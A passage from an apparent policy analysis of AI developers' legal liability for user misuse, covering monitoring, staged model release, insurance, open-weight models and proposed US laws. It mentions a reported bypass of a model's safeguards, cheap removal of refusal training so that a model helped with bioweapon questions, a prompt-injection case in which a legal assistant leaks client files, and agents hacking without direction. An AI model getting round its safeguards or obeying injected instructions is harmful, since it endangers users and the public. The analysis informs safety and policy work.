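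Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days and says it uses the data only for safety. Commercial pressure works against this safeguard because business customers don't like leaving confidential material with a supplier. Some professional testers withheld their own test questions from Fable 5 because of the policy, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* treats the policy as a question of vendor risk.

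When investigators find an abuser, the company usually closes the account and may warn the victims or the police. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of these cases in threat reports. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude against about 30 targets, and said it had closed the group's accounts and notified the organisations affected. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since early 2024.

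A developer loses little revenue by closing a criminal's account, but it is expensive to find the account and to decide whether its owner is a criminal or a security engineer. Most of the benefit goes to people with no connection to the developer. The developer's threat reports help other companies recognise the same attackers, and they bring it some publicity by making it look vigilant. But the developer chooses which cases to publish, so the reports don't show how much misuse it missed or never looked for.

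### The knowledge problem

The records that help a developer catch criminals can also help claimants prove what the developer knew, as the contrast between the Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University suits showed. Deleting records on a schedule protects a company only partly, because it must preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* and other publishers wanted them for their copyright suits.

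Liability can discourage a developer from monitoring for misuse, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that without monitoring, criminals misuse a model 100 times and each crime leads to a lawsuit against the developer. The developer loses only 10 of the suits, because it can usually say that it knew nothing. Monitoring would prevent 60 of the crimes, but in the other 40 cases the records would raise the claimant's chance of winning to 30 percent. The developer would then lose 12 suits, two more than without monitoring, despite having prevented most of the crimes.

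The result changes if courts treat a failure to monitor as careless in itself. If that gave claimants a 30 percent chance of winning against a developer with no monitoring, the developer would lose 30 suits, and monitoring would prevent 18 of those losses. Monitoring can therefore reduce or increase a developer's liability, depending on how courts treat developers that choose not to monitor.

Full immunity would remove both the punishment and the reward, while a narrower rule could remove only the punishment. A similar rule already covers online services that find child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires them to report it and protects them from most suits over the report. The rules of evidence also help a little. A claimant in federal court generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence, though many courts admit the internal investigation that led to the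 improvement.

There is no good evidence on how often developers change their behaviour because they fear creating records that could be used against them in court. Anthropic introduced its 30-day data retention while victims could sue it, so this fear did not stop that safeguard. A company that chose not to look for misuse because of the legal risk would be unlikely to announce it.

### Staged release: Project Glasswing

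By April 2026, Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Anyone who could find such flaws could also attack the software, so Anthropic first gave the model to organisations that could fix the flaws. *Claude Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later invited about 150 more.

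The main cost was about two months of lost wider sales. Anthropic also committed up to $100m in free use of its models and $4m in donations to open-source security groups. Participants who used up their credits paid $25 for each million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it generated. The public later paid $10 and $50 respectively for Fable 5.

The delay may have cost Anthropic less than it seems. The company was short of computing capacity, and a developer that can't serve everyone gives up less by starting with a few customers. When Fable 5 went on general sale on June 9, Anthropic limited how long subscribers could use it without paying extra, and said it would restore full access when capacity allowed.

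Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with the new classifiers. Anthropic kept Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, for vetted users. It had said from the start that wider release depended on strong enough safeguards, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still describes them as what "allows us to make it available to all users". A LessWrong post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, similarly argues that customers' real alternative to a guarded Fable was the weaker Opus model, not an unguarded Mythos.

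Safeguards can earn a developer money by letting it sell a model sooner. Anthropic says that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months. But safeguards earn money this way only if something already stops the company from selling the model without them, such as its own policy, concern for its reputation, or fear of the government or lawsuits.

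Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the fear of liability contributed to its restrictions on Mythos. Anthropic explains them by the danger of cyberattacks and does not mention lawsuits, but a company has little reason to publicize its legal fears. There are some legal reasons to think liability contributed little. Most victims of hacking lose money or data, and American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses to people who had no prior relationship with the defendant. An attack on a power grid could cause physical harm, but the damages might far exceed what Anthropic could pay. Anthropic had also published a policy on handling dangerous models in 2023, well before Mythos. Still, the victims of a large attack would include companies with good lawyers and detailed logs, so Anthropic's lawyers may well have worried about being sued.

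The government's influence is much easier to see. On June 12, three days after the launch, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from accessing both models, because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30.

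No lawsuit could have worked that quickly. The order also shows that pressure from outside the courts can lead to too much caution. According to Anthropic, weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the one attack demonstration in the report. Even so, the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

### What immunity would leave in place

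Pressure from business customers and bad publicity would survive immunity, though it is weakest for crimes planned in private chats. Liability insurance, by contrast, depends on lawsuits. If victims can't sue a developer over misuse, its insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to check its safeguards against misuse. Some of that pressure may be disappearing already. Older policies often covered harm from AI without mentioning it, but insurers are now moving to define or exclude such cover, as the law firm Fenwick explains. In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI:

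- one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, from general liability policies;
- one removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury;
- one removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and finished work.

The insurer Berkley has an even broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. As of July 2026, it was too early to tell how many insurers would adopt the Verisk wording, according to Insurance Journal (2026). A lawyer it quotes expects some insurers to charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them.

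An insurance exclusion makes a wealthy developer pay for more of the harm itself, so it has a stronger reason to take care. A small developer without insurance may be unable to pay for the harm. In both cases, no insurer inspects the safeguards. Charging extra for AI cover could encourage safeguards better than an exclusion if the insurer tied the price to the quality of monitoring. Exclusions also affect ordinary businesses, because Verisk's definition covers any trained model that can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A hotel without cover for its chatbot may insist on a safer model, but mainly to protect its guests and itself.

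Three statutes do reach misuse by strangers, mostly when the possible harm is very large:

- **The EU AI Act** requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code of practice that accompanies it names chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.
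- **California's SB 53** requires large developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn in damage. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fines, which go up to $1m per violation.
- **New York's RAISE Act**, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and fines of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

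Immunity from tort suits would leave the two state laws and the EU rules in force, unless Congress also preempted the state laws. These laws already affect how Anthropic organises its work. Anthropic says its compliance framework for the California and EU rules sorts models into two tiers of hacking ability, and that the tier helps determine which safeguards a model needs before broad release. But the company had similar internal policies before these laws applied, so the laws may make more difference to less careful developers.

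The size of the fines matters too. For a developer with $20bn in revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $600m, while a $1m fine in California would be trivial. California's SB 53 also lets each developer write its own plan, so a developer may face less legal risk by following a weak plan than by breaking an ambitious one.

A fraud that costs a pensioner $20,000, or a shooting that kills eight people, falls below California's threshold for catastrophe and is not the main concern of the EU code. Tort suits can work best for such harms, because a large developer could pay the damages and a victim may be able to trace the conversations. Immunity would therefore leave the biggest gap in protection against ordinary crime.

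### Open-weight models

A developer can't monitor or withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Refusal training is released with the model, but users can remove it cheaply. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) compared Meta's Llama 2 with a version that other people had retrained to answer everything. The retraining cost $200, compared with their estimate of $3m to $6m in rented computing to train the original.

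Seventeen people then spent one to three hours asking both versions how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus for use as a weapon. The altered version almost always tried to help with openly malicious requests, which the original almost always refused. No participant gathered enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close. The study had no comparison group that used only a search engine, so it can't show how much the altered model added to public sources, but it provides much stronger evidence that refusal training is easy to remove.

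Liability can therefore mainly affect what a developer does before release. A developer can test what a criminal could do with the model, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or decide not to publish. OpenAI postponed its gpt-oss models in the summer of 2025 for more safety tests, and retrained the larger one for biology and hacking to see how dangerous it could become. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats from a model's training data. The model then resisted attempts to teach it the subject for up to 10,000 training steps, far longer than models with ordinary safeguards. Leaving material out can't prevent fraud in the same way, because a model that learns from honest letters can also write fraudulent ones.

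Gopal and colleagues propose making developers liable for any misuse of released model parameters that causes more than a set amount of damage. That would give developers a reason to consider catastrophic harm when they decide whether to publish. But the threshold would limit this liability to the disasters developers are least able to pay for. For smaller harms, victims would have trouble tracing a crime to a model that ran on the criminal's own computer, and the developer could blame whoever removed the model's refusals.

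Liability could also stop useful releases. A developer earns little directly from free downloads, so even a modest legal risk might outweigh the benefit to the company. DuPont stopped selling cheap materials for implants for a similar reason. Many leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American judgment may be hard to enforce against them. If American developers withdrew, some users would switch to those models.

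Developers of open-weight models face few other pressures to be cautious. People who download a model often prefer one that refuses less, and the developer has no subscriptions to lose if its reputation suffers. The EU's rules on systemic risk and California's rules apply to open-weight models, but again they mainly cover the largest harms.

### How exposed each safeguard is

Nobody has measured how AI developers change these safeguards when their liability changes. Some ratings in the table draw on data about costs or about another industry, but the developer's response is always an inference.

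| Safeguard | Main support apart from liability | Exposure to a loss of liability | Data or inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals that protect customers | Demand from customers | Low | Inference |
| Refusals that protect only strangers | Low running cost, and business customers' concern for their own reputation | Medium | Partly data, on wrong refusals |
| Screening for weapons and hacking | Government pressure, EU and state law, and earlier sales of capable models | Low to medium | Partly data, on computing costs and the June 2026 order |
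| Investigations, bans and police referrals for ordinary crime | Publicity after visible failures | High | Inference, with indirect data from hospitals after damage caps |
| Staged release of the most capable models | Government pressure, the developer's own policy and limited computing capacity | Low to medium | Inference from one case, Project Glasswing |
| Testing and restraint before an open-weight release | EU and state law for the largest risks, and the developer's own policy | High if courts would hold the developer liable, otherwise low | Inference |

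## The White House framework and the federal bills on liability

On March 20, 2026, the Trump administration published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a short list of laws it wanted Congress to pass. The White House (2026) recommended that Congress stop states from acting to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". This could remove most of the liability that gives developers a reason to investigate misuse. The framework has no legal force, and Congress has not enacted it.

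The proposed shield has no conditions, so a developer would not need any safeguards to qualify. The same part of the framework would stop states from regulating AI development. States could still enforce "laws of general applicability against AI developers and users", including laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers and children. The White House also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules.

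### Would it stop lawsuits?

The answer depends partly on what "penalize" means. A penalty usually means a fine or a prison sentence, while damages compensate a victim. On that reading, a state could not fine a developer over a user's fraud, but the victim could still sue.

Courts don't always separate the two clearly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also barred negligence suits, because a duty backed by damages is a requirement too. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a case about a boat engine without a propeller guard, it held that a ban on any state "law or regulation" did not bar such suits. If Congress turned the recommendation into a statute, its choice between terms like these could decide whether victims can still sue.

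Several law firms expect the shield to cover lawsuits. In *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026), Lowenstein Sandler reads it as preempting private civil suits, possibly except where the model malfunctioned. Jenner & Block, in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, compares it to gun makers' statutory defences. Proskauer (2026) contrasts it with Section 230, which depends on who counts as the speaker. The new shield would apply whether or not the developer counts as the speaker.

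The exception for general laws might still save victims' suits, since negligence applies to every industry. But the exception refers to states enforcing their laws, which fits a suit by an attorney general better than a private suit for damages. Courts also tend to let a specific provision override a general one. Even if general law survives, it may not help victims much. Just Security points out that developers in the pending chatbot cases deny that their chatbots are products and deny owing a duty of care. If courts accept both arguments, the victims would have no claim under the laws the exception preserves.

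The word "unlawful" also matters because suicide is generally not a crime, so the Raines could continue their suit over their son's death. The families of murder victims would be at greater risk of having their suits barred. xAI would have a weaker defence than OpenAI, because Grok itself posted the sexualised images. A shield against American state law would not bind the courts of British Columbia, where OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge suits to be heard.

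### Is a failure to monitor the developer's own conduct?

Every negligence claim over misuse involves both a developer's carelessness and a user's crime. If the shield covered only liability for the crime, it would do very little. It would block vicarious liability, under which one party pays for another's wrong without being at fault, as employers often do for employees, but the suits against OpenAI don't depend on that. If the shield instead covered every claim in which the damage resulted from a user's crime, it would bar nearly all misuse suits.

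Tran, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines the same ambiguity in state safety laws. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have protocols for users in crisis. An operator without a protocol breaks the law regardless of what any user does, so Tran expects a law like this to survive. Duties to keep monitoring users, or to adapt safeguards as their behaviour changes, are more open to challenge, because a developer could argue that the state is really punishing it for what its users did.

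Tran therefore expects this to affect state legislatures before it affects courts. Legislators may write narrow mandates that are easy to defend, which could produce more precise laws or limit how much states attempt.

The second outcome seems more likely for monitoring. A legislature can easily require a filter for a specific kind of image, but specifying in advance what an investigator should do about a user who describes a shooting is much harder. Under negligence law, courts handle such cases by judging afterwards what a reasonable company would have done. States could try to avoid the problem by fining developers that have no monitoring system, even if no crime follows, but developers might invoke the framework's separate ban on regulating AI development.

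Congress could settle this by stating that a developer's failure to take reasonable care counts as its own conduct. Victims could then sue much as they can now, but the shield would protect developers from little besides strict and vicarious liability.

### The case for the shield

Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for the whole country. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argued in a joint article that "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so the strictest state can set the rules for all the others. A national duty of care would also be uniform, so this argument supports a federal rule but not immunity in particular.

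A second argument is that the law should punish the person who commits the crime. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, similarly argues that Congress should govern the national market and states should police harmful uses. It also warns that complex state rules burden small developers most. But swindlers often can't pay damages, and punishing them gives the developer no reason to close their accounts.

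The White House also presents preemption as necessary for "global AI dominance". Republican senators made a similar argument about China at a September hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But the recommendation covers "AI developers" without limiting the term to American companies, so a Chinese company whose model helped a criminal in Ohio could claim the same protection.

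Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues that special penalties for AI deter people from adopting it and favour large companies over start-ups. Lyons would instead apply to AI the general principles that govern harmful conduct elsewhere. This is a good argument for keeping ordinary negligence law but a weak one for the liability shield, because immunity for a single industry is also an AI-specific rule.

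### The case against it

The main objection is that the shield would remove state liability without putting anything in its place. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that when Congress has displaced state law, it has typically supplied a federal rule. The Supreme Court has also held that Congress can't just order states not to legislate and must regulate private parties in some way. Congress could probably do that by giving developers a federal right not to face these suits, since appeals courts have upheld the 2005 gun law. But victims would still have no federal claim.

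Opponents made a similar complaint about an earlier, broader proposal, a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The House of Representatives passed it in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A Senate Commerce Committee document criticizing the ban listed lawsuits it said the ban would block, including cases over scams, deepfakes and wrongful deaths. It warned that the protection would apply even when somebody used an AI system as "the tool to commit harm". Unlike the 2026 recommendation, which singles out third parties' crimes, the 2025 text didn't mention them.

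Carson objects that preemption would eliminate state protections while Congress has largely failed to pass its own. The timing also matters for safeguards, because developers would have no reason to accept a federal duty of care if Congress had already enacted the shield.

### What the labs asked for, and Bessent's answer

AI companies had been asking for some protection for at least a year before the framework. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed liability protections for companies that voluntarily worked with a federal agency on security and testing. These would include preemption of state rules on the security of the most advanced models. The framework's shield, by contrast, requires nothing of developers in return. Google argued in its submission that month that responsibility should fall on whoever controls each stage of an AI system's use, and that a model's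 developer often can't see what its customers do with it.

In September 2026, six months after the framework, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that nothing would do more for safety than making sure "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, agrees with Bessent that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

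Bessent's position rules out a general exemption for the labs, but it doesn't clearly contradict the March recommendation. The administration was responding largely to agents that had broken into other organisations' computers without any criminal directing them. A developer could be liable for such break-ins and still be immune when a fraudster uses its model. But a fraudulent letter is also something the model "generates", so Bessent's words would cover misuse too.

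Rejecting new rules because victims can sue conflicts in practice with shielding developers from those suits. Eastland quotes a researcher who says it is still unsettled whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. A shield would settle that question in the developers' favour for most misuse.

### The AI LEAD Act

Other proposals would make developers easier to sue. The most detailed is the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced that September. It would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. Claimants could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Liability for such a defect would be strict, so a developer would be liable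 even if it had "exercised all possible care".

Under the bill, a user who deliberately misuses a system and harms someone is liable as if they were a developer. The developer can also be liable for the part of the harm it caused. It could still argue that the user's crime was the only proximate cause, but the bill's reference to foreseeable misuse makes that argument harder.

The bill would fill some of the gaps in current law. It counts financial injury as harm, which would help hacking victims who have lost only money. It restricts contract terms that limit liability or limit where people can sue. Foreign developers would have to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits, though collecting a judgment from them could still be difficult.

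It fits open-weight models less well. A developer escapes strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification" only if it neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. Users can remove refusal training cheaply, so a claimant could argue that any developer should anticipate it.

The bill's biggest weakness in addressing misuse is that it focuses on the product at the time of sale or distribution. Its definition of design includes training, testing and auditing, but not investigations of users. The bill would therefore suit the claim that GPT-4o elaborated on violent thoughts, but would not easily cover the claim that OpenAI mishandled a flagged account. The Tumbler Ridge families would still need state negligence law for the claim about the account, and the bill would let states keep stronger protections.

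The sponsors' summary, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, stresses that the bill relies on liability to encourage safe design and prescribes no particular safety measures. Drug & Device Law Blog (2025), written by defence lawyers, objects that the bill's findings treat chatbots as having caused teenagers' deaths before any court had ruled that they did.

### Four other proposals

Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is a discussion draft of about 300 pages. It would require developers and businesses that deploy AI to prevent foreseeable harm, and would allow stronger state laws, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Nelson Mullins (2026) notes that the bill differs from the White House framework on developer liability, although Blackburn wrote it to put Trump's AI orders into law. Blackburn's December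 2025 outline described a duty to protect users. If the final text kept that limit, the duty would not cover a non-user whom a user defrauded or shot.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around October 1, 2026. It would amend the main federal hacking law, which generally requires proof of intent. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. Supporters argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

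The bill covers only one kind of misuse, but it targets the relevant safeguards directly. Developers could also face criminal penalties for what amounts to carelessness. They might respond by refusing legitimate security work, much as Craigslist closed its personals section because of FOSTA.

Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released on October 7, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by AI agents (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability for catastrophic harm, argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the labs. This is a real difficulty, but claimants can usually obtain internal records once a judge lets their case proceed.

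Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different kind of bill. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block unsafe releases, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This could strengthen staged release more than any lawsuit. But the bill would also override state AI laws, and its design requirement would not address ordinary fraud, because it covers only catastrophes.

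None of the five had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who could sue | Standard of care | Misuse by users | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, groups of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general | Reasonable care, plus strict liability for defects | Covers foreseeable misuse; the user is liable too | Introduced in September 2025 and sent to the Judiciary Committee |
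| Blackburn's draft | Private claimants and attorneys general, according to the 2025 outline | Duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Covered if foreseeable, but possibly only for harm to users | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Federal and state attorneys general, and probably victims under the existing hacking law | Reasonable safeguards against hacking | Covers hacking by agents; operators can be liable too | Introduced around October 1, 2026 |
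| CLAIM Act | Third parties harmed by agents | Strict liability | Concerned mainly with harm by agents | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Not announced | Duty to design against catastrophic risks | Includes biological and nuclear threats | Under negotiation, with no public text in mid-September 2026 |

Two further bills, the RISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, would instead offer developers protection on conditions.

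### Preemption since the framework

Trump had already tried to restrain state AI laws by executive order in December 2025. The Justice Department set up a task force in January to challenge these laws in court, but as of June the Commerce Department had not published its overdue list of "onerous" state laws, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The privacy group EPIC, which has contested each of these moves, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). Because the task force targets state AI laws, it poses little direct threat to ordinary negligence suits, and a general bar on those suits would have to come from Congress.

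In June, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Unlike the White House, they proposed federal duties in exchange. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, with civil penalties for large developers that don't comply. Those duties would support safeguards against catastrophic misuse even if some state laws were preempted.

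Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections have made an unconditional liability shield less likely. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.

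## Protection in exchange for disclosure: the RISE Act and Illinois SB 3444

Unlike the protection the White House recommended, the federal RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444 would protect AI developers only if they meet certain conditions, mainly publishing information about their models. This costs much less than running a monitoring team, so the effect on safeguards depends on who reads the published documents and whether developers have to follow them.

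### The RISE Act and professional errors

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* that June. If a doctor asks a model for a drug dose, gets a wrong answer and harms a patient, the patient can currently try to sue both the doctor and the developer. Under the bill, a developer that met its conditions would be immune, and the patient could sue only the doctor.

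The immunity covers "errors" that a model makes when a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. The professional must hold a licence, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment, as doctors, lawyers and engineers do. An error can be false, misleading or incomplete output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", or a failure to do something the product is presented as able to do. Because the definition includes foreseeable harm, the bill would protect careless developers.

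To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before deployment and keep them current:

- A **model card** describes the training data, the tests and their results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards against errors. It must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so the standard would fall if the whole industry published less.
- A **model specification** contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. These include its standing instructions, any "constitution" used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate its answers.

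The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the model's known limitations and the ways it fails. It can redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. The bill has no exception for security, which could make misuse easier. The raters' guidance, for example, may explain which questions about weapons the model should refuse, and that would interest anyone trying to get around the refusals.

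The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than negligence.

A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a "new and material failure mode". If it discovers on March 1 that its model sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms, it has until March 31 to disclose the problem. A patient harmed on March 20 cannot sue the developer unless it was reckless. If the developer misses the deadline, a patient harmed on April 10 can sue, but only if the missing update caused the harm. The developer can argue that an update would have made no difference if the doctor never read model cards.

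The rule requires the developer to disclose a fault but not to fix it, though leaving a known and dangerous fault in place might count as recklessness. The 30-day period starts only when the developer discovers the fault, so a developer that tests less will face fewer deadlines.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's office says in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the RISE Act "doesn't create blanket immunity" and leaves professionals responsible for their advice. The office argues that current law exposes developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly.

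That argument is fairly strong for professional errors. A doctor can check the model's answer, usually has malpractice insurance, and chooses which model to use. If a model card shows a high error rate, doctors and their insurers can insist on a better product. In Tsoy's analysis of the AI supply chain, moving liability from a developer to its business customers did no harm because the price adjusted, and doctors have a similar relationship with developers. But some errors are easy for a developer to prevent and almost impossible for a doctor to notice, and the bill puts liability for those errors on the wrong party.

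Very little of this applies to deliberate misuse, so the RISE Act would not affect most misuse suits. A scammer has no licence and no clients, and a pensioner who receives a fake bank letter had no reason to read the model card. A model that writes working attack code for a criminal has also not made an error in the ordinary sense.

The two kinds of harm can overlap when a criminal attacks a professional's tools. Suppose a criminal hides instructions in a document, and a lawyer's AI assistant follows them and sends out a client's files. If the developer had presented the assistant as able to ignore hidden instructions, it could call the failure an error in professional work and claim immunity. Immunity would probably not weaken the developer's safeguards much, because the client could still sue the law firm, which would then want a more secure assistant.

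### SB 3444 and disasters

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, on February 4, 2026. The bill applies to developers of "frontier models", defined as models whose training used more than 10^26 computational operations or cost more than $100m in computing. This would cover the largest American labs.

The shield applies only to a "critical harm". A frontier model must have caused or "materially enabled" the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1bn in property damage. The harm must also have come about in one of two ways:

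- somebody created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
- the model acted "with no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The bill is therefore narrower than some news reports suggested. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes the shield as covering disasters of that size in general, including those involving weapons. But the shield would not cover a school shooting, or a fraud or cyberattack that people directed, even one that did $5bn of damage. The families in the Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University cases could sue as they do now. Among cases of deliberate misuse, the bill mainly concerns weapons of mass destruction.

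The threshold would have odd results. If a nerve agent injured 99 people, they could all sue the developer for negligence, but if it injured 100, none of them could, provided the developer had met the conditions.

Those conditions are that the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, and that it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Under the bill, such a developer "shall not be held liable". The bill does not limit this protection to private suits, so it might also block a claim by the state.

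### Does the developer have to follow its protocol?

Under SB 3444, a developer must have "adhered to" its protocol "prior to the release of the frontier model", so it must follow the protocol, but apparently only until release. A claimant could argue that the phrase only sets a date by which the protocol must be in operation, but the wording favours the developer.

The limit matters most for monitoring. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor for and respond to critical harm, but a developer can monitor public use of a model only after releasing it. The developer could therefore publish a good monitoring plan, drop the plan the day after release and keep its immunity.

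The bill also sets no minimum for the protocol's quality. The protocol must summarise the developer's tests, its danger thresholds, its mitigations and its security practices. For each threshold, it has to include only "an illustrative summary of the potential actions the developer may take". The transparency report must summarise the test results and the steps taken to address any risks. A developer can redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets or proprietary information.

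Some developers could qualify without publishing anything new:

- **Similar models.** The publication requirements do not apply if the developer doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it has already evaluated in a similar way.
- **EU rules.** A developer with a similar protocol qualifies if it "agrees to be bound" by the EU's requirements for general-purpose models. The bill does not mention whether it actually complies with them.
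- **A federal agreement.** A developer with a similar protocol also qualifies if it lets a federal agency study and evaluate its models and publish information about those already released.
- **Another state's law.** Compliance with a "substantially similar" state framework counts as compliance with the bill.

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. If an Illinois court considered that law similar enough to SB 3444's requirements, those developers could get the immunity at no extra cost. The developer in the first section's example spent $1m on a published document before moving to cheaper safeguards, but under SB 3444 a developer might not have to spend even that.

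In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI urged California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI, 2025). This is similar to the EU and federal routes in SB 3444, but the California proposal would have spared companies duplicate paperwork, whereas under SB 3444 signing such an agreement leads to immunity.

### A hypothetical chemical attack

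Suppose a developer publishes a weak protocol, in which it promises one round of chemical weapons tests before release and says it "may consider" more safeguards if the results are worrying. The tests show that the model gives useful help with nerve agents. The developer publishes a summary, adds light refusal training and releases the model to everyone. Over three months, a man in Chicago uses it to plan an attack. The monitoring system flags his account six times, but nobody reviews it. The attack seriously injures 140 people, and they sue the developer for negligence.

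The developer would have to argue both that its model did not contribute to the attack and that, if it did, the harm was critical and the shield applies. The table shows which of the victims' possible claims would survive, though the victims would still have to prove them.

| Alleged failure | Does the claim survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training was too weak | Only if the developer was reckless | The protocol didn't promise anything stronger |
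| The company skipped the promised test | Yes | It did not follow its protocol before release, so it loses the shield |
| The company released the model to everyone despite the results | Only if this was reckless | The protocol said only that it "may consider" more safeguards |
| Nobody checked the flagged account | Probably only if this was reckless | The duty to follow the protocol ended at release |
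| Staff read the attack plans and left the account open | Quite possibly | Knowledge of the danger is evidence of recklessness |

The claim about release to the public is stronger because the company had seen the test results. The company would lose its protection if a court found that it had consciously ignored a serious risk.

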